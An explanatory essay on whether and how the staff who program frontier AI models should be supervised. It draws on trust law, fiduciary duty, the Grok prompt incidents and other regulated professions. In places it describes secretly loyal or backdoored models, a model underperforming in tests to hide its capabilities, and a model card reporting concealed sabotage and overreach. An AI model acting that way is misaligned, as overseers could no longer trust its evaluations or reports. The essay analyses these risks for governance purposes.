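# Who should supervise the people who program powerful AI systems

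## Who programs a frontier model, and what a position of trust is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models, and hundreds of millions of people use their products. Inside each company, a fairly small group of staff decides what the model will help with, what it will refuse, whose instructions come first and how it handles contested subjects. People outside the company are affected by these decisions but mostly cannot inspect how the staff reached them. Supervision, or oversight, is the standing power of someone other than the developer's own decision-makers to inspect that work, demand reasons for it and impose consequences. Whether these staff need supervision, and from whom, depends a good deal on which parts of making a model involve human decisions and on what makes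 a job a position of trust.

### Where people decide how a model behaves

The word "program" applies only loosely to a frontier model. In conventional software, a programmer writes instructions, and anyone with the source code can look for the line that causes a given behaviour. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a training process adjusts little by little until the network's outputs score well on some measure. None of these numbers corresponds to an instruction such as "be polite about religion". In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection and picks up language and knowledge on the way. In post-training, the developer adjusts it further, using examples of good conduct and scores for its answers, until it behaves like a usable assistant. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes both phases for Claude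 Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model, in about two sentences. It reports training on large and diverse datasets, then substantial post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

Training a frontier model involves many human choices, beginning with the data. Research staff choose which sources to include, what to filter out and what to write specially. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic mixed public web text, private data and data from users who had opted in, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*. These choices affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog trained a model on machine-written documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably, texts that resemble ordinary pretraining material. The model then behaved more as its developer intended,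 and the improvement lasted through later training. Outsiders can read a summary of the data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, but the collection itself is private. No developer appears to publish how many of its staff can alter it.

Outsiders can see far more of the model specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone on the staff may comment or propose a change, a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, and dozens of people have contributed wording. OpenAI keeps the versions in a public repository, though *Sharing the latest Model Spec* warned that the company would not announce every update. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and credits its writers by name. According to *Claude's Constitution*,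 Amanda Askell wrote most of it, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, three others made significant contributions, and several Claude models supplied first drafts of some passages. Speaking for himself in a talk at Yale Law School, Carlsmith (2026) said that a very small number of people write documents of this kind, with input from many more across the organisation.

Developers choose whether to publish the documents they train a model on, and they can publish them late. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its own values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training. Anthropic published the full document only afterwards, as Willison recounts in *Claude’s new constitution*, so for some weeks the public was using a model without being able to read the document it was trained on. The rules for amending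 the document are less detailed than the document itself. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz asked Anthropic for a modest commitment to always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and to disclose any decision to override either of them.

A specification also records only what the developer intends. OpenAI aims to write up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and it describes the Model Spec as an interface rather than an implementation. The implementation lies largely in the examples and graders used in post-training. A grader is a person, a program or another model that scores answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. In a 2023 post also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledged that human feedback on outputs had until then set a model's values implicitly. Much of this work is now automatic.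 Carlsmith explained that Claude receives the constitution and uses it to make judgments while producing training data, so "ethical" in the document means, in some sense, whatever Claude takes it to mean at that moment.

Someone on the staff still designs the scenarios, chooses which examples to keep and sets the scoring, and these choices can have surprisingly large effects. On the Alignment Science Blog, the Anthropic researchers reported that training a model on a small set of chat transcripts, in which it advises a user on an ethical dilemma, cut its rate of misconduct to zero on a different test, in which it handles a dilemma by itself with software tools. If a small dataset can do that much good, whoever picks the dataset holds considerable power and could probably use it to do harm too. Yet Carlsmith lists the training data and some of the techniques among the things the public cannot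 see. Of all the stages, post-training probably has the widest gap between how much the staff can influence the model and how much the public can see.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's own words, is much simpler. The developer's staff write one for the company's own chatbot, and each business that builds on the model writes another. Changing it requires no retraining, and an edit takes effect in the next conversation. This makes it the easiest place for one person to alter a model's behaviour quickly, as changes to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, showed in 2025. Some developers publish their prompts, but readers have to take the developer's word that the published prompt is the one in use. Willison notes that the constitution, at over 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), is more than ten times as long as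 the published prompt for Opus 4.5. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Managers and research leads can also decide to use a model inside the company well before any release, and outsiders see very little of this. Anthropic wrote its constitution for mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Carlsmith would like specifications to cover internal models too, including research versions and "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals. This gap matters because Claude already helps to produce training data, so whoever chooses which model to use internally also partly chooses what will shape the next one.

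The last step is release, which senior management decides on the advice of staff who have tested the model. Developers usually explain the decision in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed some increase in misaligned behaviour, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage and a tendency to overreach when operating a computer, and judged that none of it was serious enough to affect the decision to deploy. That may well have been right, but it was a judgment call, and readers of the card learned of it after the company had made it.

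### What makes a position one of trust

A position of trust is a role with three features: the holder has wide discretion, other people's interests depend on how the holder uses it, and those people cannot readily check that use. Many jobs have only one or two of these features. A chess master has wide discretion, and the audience cannot follow the reasoning, but the audience's interests do not depend on the moves.

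Criminal law has had to define a position of trust with some care, because courts punish its abuse. Section 3B1.3 of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which advise federal judges on sentencing, covers this abuse. Under the text in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* (2013), a judge adds two levels to the seriousness of an offence if abusing a public or private position of trust, or using a special skill, significantly helped the offender commit or conceal it. The Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments* reports that judges applied the section to 1,077 people in fiscal year 2025, or 1.8 per cent of those counted, but does not separate abuse of trust from use of a special skill in that figure.

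A position of trust, according to the official commentary, is marked by professional or managerial discretion, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 492* describes as "substantial discretionary judgment that is ordinarily given considerable deference". An appeals court opinion on FindLaw quotes the commentary's examples, which include a lawyer who embezzles from a client while serving as guardian and a bank executive who runs a fraudulent loan scheme. The same court calls the meaning of the term a "vexed question". Access alone is not enough. The note that Amendment 492 replaced had excluded ordinary bank tellers, and the D.C. Circuit reached a similar result for a courier in *United States v. Gary Stephen West* (1995). The trial judge had added six months to West's sentence because his clients trusted him with large sums of money and with information that led to more. The appeals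 court disagreed because a courier's job lacked the professional or managerial discretion that the commentary requires.

The distinction applies fairly well to AI companies. A contractor who scores answers against a fixed rubric resembles the teller, while the researcher who writes the rubric is more like the guardian. An engineer who can copy the weights but has no say in the model's behaviour resembles the courier, and poses a possibly severe security problem rather than a problem of trust in this sense.

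The American text also refers to how hard the work is to check. People in positions of trust ordinarily work under "significantly less supervision" than others, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, in another opinion on FindLaw, treats minimal supervision as half of the definition. The 1998 commentary, which LSU Law reprints in *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill*, gives an example of abuse in which the position made the offence harder to detect. Read literally, the test implies that a job stops being a position of trust once someone supervises it closely. That is useful to a sentencing judge, who wants to know why the crime was easy, but when deciding who ought to have a supervisor, it is more useful to know how hard it would be for the people affected to check the work themselves.

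British law shows the element of dependence more clearly. Section 4 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* applies to people who hold a position in which they are expected to safeguard another's financial interests, or at least not to act against them, and who dishonestly abuse that position, by act or omission, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The Act's official notes list the usual relationships (trustee and beneficiary, director and company, professional and client, employee and employer) and include the example of an employee who clones the company's software products in order to sell them. The victim in that example is the employer, and a developer's staff plainly owe their company this kind of loyalty already. It is much less clear whether they owe anything comparable to the people who use the model, or on whom others use it. Section 4 would not settle that question, because the offence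 covers only financial interests. The American provision does not provide a system of supervision either, because it applies only after someone has committed a crime.

Fiduciary duty comes closer. It is the legal duty of someone who holds power over another's interests to use that power loyally and carefully on that person's behalf, and it binds trustees, company directors, lawyers and doctors, among others. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two justifications from legal scholarship. The first is that some people are especially vulnerable, as a patient relying on a surgeon's judgment is compared with someone buying shoes, and so need more protection. The second is that a contract cannot specify in advance everything an expert should do, and monitoring the expert would be too expensive for the client. The law therefore imposes broad duties of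 loyalty and care and lets a court review the expert's conduct afterwards. Courts work out what these duties require in each field, such as avoiding conflicts of interest for lawyers or investing prudently for trustees. A fiduciary whose beneficiaries want different things must balance their interests without favouritism, though not necessarily equally. Benthall and Shekman stress that the law has not settled how any of this applies to AI systems.

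### What to supervise, and which failures to look for

"Supervising AI developers" can mean supervising individual developers, the company, the development process or the finished model. A supervisor could vet, license or discipline individual developers. The company is the legal entity, with its owners, budget and incentives. The process is the sequence of decisions from data to release, including the records and approvals. The finished model is the set of weights in use, which a tester can prompt without knowing anything about its makers.

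Success with one of these does not guarantee much about the others. Honest staff can work in a company with bad commercial incentives, and a sound process can yield a flawed model. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* describes Tricia Griffin's doctoral interviews with more than 40 senior AI developers. Griffin points to the problem of many hands, in which hundreds of people may contribute to a product and it becomes hard to assign blame. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives but still expect individual developers to account for their choices. Carlsmith worries about a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a password that makes a model drop its restraints for whoever knows it. The published constitution would not reveal one, and he thinks even seeing the full training pipeline would not be enough to rule one out. That would take fairly comprehensive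 oversight of the whole company.

Abuse of a position of trust means knowingly using it for purposes it wasn't granted for, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance one person's or group's interests. Negligence means taking less care than a competent person would, such as by skipping a test or approving a dataset without reading it. Honest error means that people were loyal and careful but the model still turned out wrong. In fiduciary terms, abuse breaches the duty of loyalty, negligence breaches the duty of care, and honest error breaches neither.

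Many of the errors made in programming frontier models are honest ones. OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with its specification, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have acquired mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone intending it, and possibly without the models being aware of it. Honest error is hard to distinguish from negligence in a young field with few settled standards of care. One of Griffin's interviewees, for example, had looked for a compromise between fairness and safety without understanding its implications, and it is unclear what a competent colleague would have known.

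All three failures can produce the same symptom, such as a model that steers users towards one company's products. An employee may have arranged it, a reviewer may have approved a batch of promotional text without enough scrutiny, or the model may have unexpectedly learned the bias from harmless examples. Tests of the finished model could reveal the bias in each case, but investigators would need records of who changed what, and why, to tell the cases apart. The remedies also differ, because punishment may deter the employee and perhaps make the reviewer more careful, but it can do little about a mistake that nobody knew how to avoid.

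## Why programming powerful AI is said to be a position of trust

The case for supervising the people who program frontier models works by comparison with jobs that societies already supervise. Written out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The staff of a few developers have wide discretion over how frontier models behave.
2. Most of the people whom those models affect have not consented to the staff's decisions and cannot check them.
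3. If the staff abuse their discretion, or use it carelessly, the harm could be vast, and some of it could be irreversible.
4. Societies supervise other roles with these features, and are right to.
5. Someone should therefore supervise the people who program frontier models.

The claim about discretion is factual, and developers' own accounts of how they write specifications and choose training data support it fairly well. The claim that outsiders cannot check the work is also factual, though developers could make it less true by publishing more. The claim about consent is harder to classify. It is a fact that nobody outside the companies voted on a model specification, but whether users consent to one by accepting the terms of service is a moral question. People who never use the model but are affected by how others use it have not accepted any terms.

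The claim about harm is a forecast and by far the most disputed of the factual premises. The argument may not depend on all of it, since a family solicitor holds a position of trust even though the worst they can do is ruin some clients. The scale of the harm mainly affects how much supervision is justified. Whether the harm can be reversed affects when supervision should happen, because a court that reviews a trustee's conduct afterwards is of little use if nobody can undo the damage.

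The fourth premise combines a fact about what societies do with a moral judgment that they are right to do it. The conclusion also relies on the unstated moral rule that similar jobs deserve similar treatment. A critic can therefore accept all the facts and still reject the conclusion, for instance by arguing that every available supervisor would be less competent than the developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection in 2003.

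### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on who should be trusted

In the early 2000s the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to build a "Friendly AI", a superintelligent system that would reliably benefit humanity. In its documents, the institute dismissed regulation as unnecessary, arguing that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem well. Bill Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also doubted that researchers would have the final say. He argued that the corporations and governments that own the largest machines would give them their own values, which he took to be profit for corporations and political and military power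 for governments. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it. In a message two days later, Hibbard added that the people who teach young AIs should face public monitoring and the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons.

Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow, had replied on the same mailing lists within a day. He did not believe that government workers could tell from an AI design whether it was safe (Yudkowsky, 2003). Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. In his answer of 29 May, Hibbard (2003) proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, should have human happiness as its only initial value and should recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Under the milder of his two enforcement schemes, private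 projects would need a licence, inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they had complied.

The rule itself has aged badly, because a single modern AI chip reaches roughly that speed, and a machine that learns to value smiling faces may produce them in ways nobody wanted. The enforcement scheme has aged much better, since a licence, an inspector and a burden of proof are useful even before anyone has found the right values to write down.

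Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, accepted much of the moral case for restraining programmers but left out the politics. People who program a Friendly AI, he wrote, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He said they should build it to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and to act where those wishes agree, rather than write their own favourite principles into it. He repeated the point in *What I Think, If Not Why*, ruling out libertarianism, socialism or anything else the programmers happen to think is a good idea.

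Yudkowsky called this a matter of professional ethics, which is demanding but relies on programmers to restrain themselves. He conceded that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. The programmers choose how the machine defines what people want, and different definitions might lead to quite different futures. He considered a "Last Judge", a person who could veto the predicted outcome, but he thought such a check would be hard to set up safely, and the programmers would still appoint the judge. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the proposal discounted politics in the years before anyone builds the machine and implicitly depended on one institute getting there first. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the method for people who are extremely confident that they can align a very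 advanced AI with complicated targets, so it is of little help to a developer deciding what a chatbot should say about a contested subject.

In 2003, Yudkowsky was worried about AI that could rapidly improve itself. But he wrote that he might dismiss the matter as ordinary politics if there were instead variables that governments could understand and that affected disputed social outcomes. Model specifications and system prompts look very much like such variables.

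### Abuse: how a few people could use AI to seize power

The fullest version of the argument from abuse concerns coups. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take control of a state, including an established democracy. They think the most likely culprits are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Three things would make a coup easier: AI systems with singular loyalties, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

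A singular loyalty is an AI system's open loyalty to one person. A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of human workers, but a developer could train an AI workforce to obey one person. This can begin without a plot. In one scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical constraints as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The company then has a workforce that will carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal. Those orders could include planting a hidden loyalty in the next model, which may not be illegal.

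A secretly loyal model, like a spy, appears to serve whoever deploys it and passes security tests, but advances someone else's interests when it can. A chief executive could tell the company's AI engineers to build such a loyalty into the next model, which would build it into the one after that, until an army or a ministry bought a model that had it. Even a careful inspection before purchase might come too late, because compromised systems inside the company could already be working to get the model through it. Auditors could look for secret loyalties, but a company well ahead of its auditors might be able to hide them.

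Exclusive access means a few people can use much more capable systems than anyone else. According to the report, when it came out in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose what the models they used internally could do. An executive could demand unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and then use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The dangers also reinforce one another. An obedient AI workforce can plant secret loyalties in models, and a secretly loyal model can deliberately underperform in tests so that outsiders underestimate the capabilities its master controls.

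Much of this depends on AI replacing the colleagues a person would otherwise need. Davidson explains in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that people trying to seize power have until now had to rely on many others, so they have needed justifications their supporters could accept and could rarely be brazen about it. He mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. AI systems that can do the work of reluctant soldiers and civil servants would remove that constraint.

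Something similar could happen on a small scale inside an AI company. An engineer who is ordered to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system can refuse, ask awkward questions, or tell a journalist or a regulator. If the company has replaced that engineer with a system that follows instructions, no human is there to resist the order or witness it. An outside supervisor would then have to provide the check that the engineer used to provide.

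All of this assumes AI far beyond what existed when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote. They have in mind systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots which fully replace soldiers. Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous in the way they describe only once governments and armies rely on such systems. They note that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would overtake human experts within five or ten years. They also concede that the deception researchers could train into a model in 2025 was basic and easy to discover, and that it would then have been very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

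They therefore support the premise about vast harm only as a conditional forecast, though the condition is worth watching. How soon it is met probably depends less on chatbots than on how much of a developer's own research AI takes over, because that leaves fewer people who would notice.

They regard senior executives as the most significant threat, so vetting only researchers would miss the people with the most power to override everyone else. They also list heads of state as a possible threat, and a government that took control of the developers could move the danger without reducing it. They hope that even powerful people will accept strong checks, since none of these people can be sure who will end up in a position to seize power.

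### Negligence: harm without bad intentions

Yudkowsky wrote to Hibbard that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident". A year later he said he was more worried about brilliant, well-meaning researchers with venture capital than about terrorists writing an AI. He expected the researchers to get there first, with exactly the same outcome. An AI system pursues what its programmers specified, which may not be what they meant. In one example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a system trained to make people smile ends up covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Kind programmers are no less likely than selfish ones to make this mistake, and it does more harm when the system is more capable.

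Yudkowsky thought that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe if its researchers didn't understand enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch. He did not conclude that programmers need a supervisor, and if he is right, a supervisor who knows less than the staff adds very little. Hibbard pointed out that government workers already regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because reactor physics is far better understood than the inner workings of neural networks.

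Benjamin Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) gives a better answer, based on what developers owe their users. It divides the duty of care into a duty to act competently on what you know and a duty to find out what you need to know. Someone who could have found out and did not is in breach even if every decision turned out well. One of the paper's examples is a user who slips into delusion over weeks of conversation with a chatbot that keeps agreeing. The user, reading one exchange at a time, may never notice the drift, but the developer can see such patterns across many users' logs. A developer that could look for them and does not has failed in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

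A supervisor with less expertise than the developer may be unable to tell whether a model is safe, but can still ask whether the developer ran the obvious tests, what it found and who read the results. Lange would also let reviewers with no commercial tie to the developer examine any claim that monitoring is too expensive. He admits that a developer that watches for harm has to watch its users more closely, and so gains more power over them.

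### Grok in 2025

A change to xAI's chatbot Grok is an example of misused or careless discretion, though on a much smaller scale than a coup. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk was never involved. Users could find the instruction because xAI let them read the system prompt, and the company reversed the change after they pointed it out.

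In the second case, in the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, Musk's social network, and it began posting replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users who had asked about a baseball player's performance or a picture of a dog got replies on the same subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and core values. The company also acknowledged that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

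xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to add checks so that employees could not modify a prompt without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, Cheddar reported. These were sensible measures, but they dealt mainly with prompts. The Decoder noted that in tests that April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected other methods, such as further training. That is plausible but unproven, since a chatbot's answers can also shift with the sources it retrieves. When someone called for openness about these other controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point."

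In July the company itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). An internal review can stop an employee who acts alone, but it is a poor check on a change the company wants, because the reviewers work for the people who ordered it.

Days after Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had improved significantly, it praised Hitler and repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Fourteen senators and two House members, from both parties, listed these incidents in a letter to Musk, which the U.S. Senate (2025) published. They asked which checks xAI had actually put in place after May and how it tested updates before releasing them. They also asked whether tests had shown any warning signs before the May and July updates and, if so, why xAI had released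 the updates anyway. They requested written answers by 11 August. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it falls well short of supervision because the senders cannot use it to inspect anything or impose a penalty.

The episodes strongly support the premise about discretion, since one person could alter how a widely used chatbot treated a political subject. They barely support the premise about vast harm, because the damage, though ugly, was visible and quickly reversible. Which kind of failure they were is much harder to say. By Babuschkin's account, the February employee meant to help and skipped a step, which sounds like negligence, while the May change looks more deliberate. In both cases the public relies mostly on xAI's account of who did it and why, and xAI had an obvious interest in how the changes were explained.

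### Whether large teams make supervision unnecessary

A developer might reply that hundreds of people build a frontier model, so no single employee has enough power to need a supervisor. This objection has some merit. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue similarly that it would have been hard to hide a secret loyalty in 2025, because doing so would have taken considerable technical effort and colleagues might well have noticed.

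But a large team protects outsiders only if its members see a change, understand it and feel able to object. The February edit to Grok went live even though xAI had reviewers. Changing a model's weights takes more people than changing a prompt, but it will take fewer as AI does more of the engineering, so it would be unwise for outsiders to count on teams staying this large.

Even when hundreds of employees share power, they still work for one company and answer to the same executives. Hibbard expected the organisation, not the individual researcher, to set an AI's values, and people outside the company gain little from having many employees involved in that decision. Lange suggests a reasonable way to divide responsibility, in which whoever exercises the relevant control has the duties, and people who share control share the duties. Applying this to a real training run would require good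 records.

### Whether developers are fiduciaries, and for whom

Lange makes a careful attempt to place developers under fiduciary law. Developers control things that matter to users' welfare, including their attention, mental health and ability to make decisions. Users cannot check how developers use that control, and over months they come to rely on the developer's judgment. Lange does not think these conditions are enough to make developers fiduciaries, because an employer also has discretion over an employee's welfare without being a fiduciary.

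The missing element is an undertaking, meaning an express or implied commitment to act in another person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Lange finds it in the product's design. An assistant built for advice or companionship expresses concern for the user and invites reliance, and fiduciary law typically holds a party to such an undertaking even if the contract disclaims it. A general-purpose assistant can also qualify if someone uses it for months and trusts it with personal information.

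He derives four duties from the undertaking: loyalty, care, good faith (using authority only for purposes consistent with the relationship) and candour about material facts. Loyalty is probably the most demanding for a commercial developer. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture that she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because her judgment was conflicted. Likewise, a developer that tunes its model to keep users talking, and earns money when they do, has a conflict of interest whether or not anyone is harmed, so a supervisor applying this standard could act before harm occurs. The developer must eliminate the conflict, insulate its decisions from it or, if neither is possible, stop the activity.

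Lange gives a basis for developers' duties to individual users. He takes no position on what developers owe to society, and he leaves conflicts between users for later work. The argument for supervision, however, is largely about other people, such as the citizens of a country where someone attempts a coup, or Jewish people who never used Grok but were the subject of its posts. The developer gave these people no undertaking, and they did not rely on one.

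Loyalty to users may even be harmful. An assistant loyal only to its user would help with a plan that hurts everyone else, and that user could be an official plotting to seize power.

It is hard to show that AI developers are fiduciaries for the public. A developer that publicly promises to build AI for everyone's benefit has arguably taken on some obligation, but hardly anyone relies on that promise as a patient relies on a surgeon. Public office is a closer model, because a judge owes duties to people who did not choose her and may not trust her. But those duties come with the powers of her office, which a constitution or statute creates, and no constitution or statute has created such an office for AI developers. Calling developers public fiduciaries therefore assumes a political decision that the argument was supposed to justify.

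Even the narrower duties to users have critics. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" for their users. In 2019 two other legal scholars, Lina Khan and David Pozen, objected that the directors of such companies already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and cannot be wholly loyal to both groups if the company makes its money by holding users' attention. Lange also reports that they doubt such duties can be enforced at scale and worry that the fiduciary label will displace stronger measures.

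Lange responds by claiming less than Balkin did. He limits the duties to long-running relationships with AI assistants, applies them to how a developer organises its work rather than to individual lawsuits, and offers them as a complement to regulation. This addresses the worry about displacing stronger measures fairly well, but does much less to address the worry about shareholders. Lange recommends separating the staff who are responsible for engagement figures from the staff who design what users experience, but this separation will last only as long as the board tolerates any lost revenue. His final remedy, stopping the conflicted activity, would cost shareholders the most.

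Adding the public as a beneficiary would make the directors' position even harder. Trustees sometimes balance several beneficiaries, but those beneficiaries usually have claims on the same fund, while shareholders, users and bystanders may want opposite things from the same model. Directors are poorly placed to judge whether they have balanced these interests fairly, which is a reason to have someone outside the company check, whether or not a court would call the directors fiduciaries.

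## How other trusted occupations are supervised

Doctors, reactor operators, aircraft makers, company auditors and senior bankers all make decisions that the people relying on them cannot easily check. In each case, someone outside the employer can stop the work or end a career. Some of these systems license individuals while others mostly supervise the firm, and they have not worked equally well. The table also includes two arrangements that failed: the rating of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and an American attempt to license software engineers.

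| Who is supervised | By whom | Against what standard | Heaviest sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (UK) | General Medical Council, with a separate tribunal | Fitness to practise, under the council's guidance | Removal from the register |
| Reactor operators (US) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Examinations, operating tests, fitness-for-duty rules | Loss of licence; closure of the plant |
| Aircraft makers (US) | Federal Aviation Administration, partly through the makers' own staff | Airworthiness rules | Loss of certificates; grounding |
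| Auditors of listed companies (US) | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | The board's auditing standards | Fines; a ban on auditing listed companies |
| Senior bankers (UK) | Two financial regulators | Reasonable steps within a named area of responsibility | Fines; a ban from the industry |
| Issuers of mortgage securities (before 2008) | Rating agencies that the issuers chose and paid | The agencies' own estimates of risk | A low rating, which a rival agency might not give |
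| Software engineers (Texas, from 1998) | Texas Board of Professional Engineers | Examinations or long experience | Loss of a licence that few needed |

### Licences for doctors and reactor operators

Doctors in Britain must register with the General Medical Council and hold a licence from it, and they normally have to show every five years that they are still fit to practise. The council investigates complaints and sends serious ones to a tribunal, which can attach conditions to a doctor's practice, suspend the doctor or strike them off. The tribunal can also suspend a doctor before the complaint is proved, which protects patients during an investigation that may take years.

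When a patient sues a doctor for negligence, courts mainly ask what other competent doctors would have done. Under the rule in *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment, although judges can reject an opinion that has no logical basis. This works because medicine is a large profession whose members can criticise a colleague's treatment without criticising their own employer's product. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for one of a few competing companies, so a court would find it harder to assemble witnesses with that independence.

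Licensing did little to stop Harold Shipman, a general practitioner near Manchester who murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998. The General Medical Council had known since 1976 that he had forged prescriptions to feed an addiction, and had let him keep practising. He signed many of his victims' death certificates himself, so he wrote the main record of those deaths. An official inquiry later criticised the council for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients', and doctors elected by their colleagues lost their majority on the council.

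The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator only for a particular plant, after a written examination and an operating test, and the licence lasts six years. Only licensed operators, and trainees under their direction, may handle the reactor's controls. Fitness-for-duty rules require random drug and alcohol tests and limit working hours. Anyone who wants unescorted access to protected areas, including a maintenance contractor, must also pass checks on their criminal record, work history, finances and psychological condition.

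The rules for nuclear reactors require a licence for people with discretion over how the reactor runs and vetting for people who only have access. They treat discretion and access as separate risks, which are easy to confuse at an AI company.

The NRC can also act against the plant. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty, and the station stayed shut for about two years. Individual licences, though, cover only the people at the controls. Even an operator with a spotless record could have done little about the way nuclear power was governed in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. According to research described in *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), that governance encouraged people to overlook awkward safety findings while keeping up formal compliance.

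### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Before an airline can fly a new model of American aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design. The agency has too few specialists to examine everything itself, so the law allows it to delegate work to qualified people at the manufacturer. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" are employees who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The practice is more than 50 years old, and a programme the FAA set up in 2005 widened the range of tasks companies could take on. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to keep anything novel or critical for its own staff.

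The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, the plane's manufacturer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft. The MAX had new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor. False readings led MCAS to force down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

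In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of Boeing's representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House committee found several cases in which representatives had not passed important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to, although some of them had raised the same issues inside Boeing. Senior FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists to support Boeing's business interests, as they did over a problem with the MAX's rudder cables.

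Democratic staff wrote the House report, often in harsh language, but the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation programme did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had just 47 employees.

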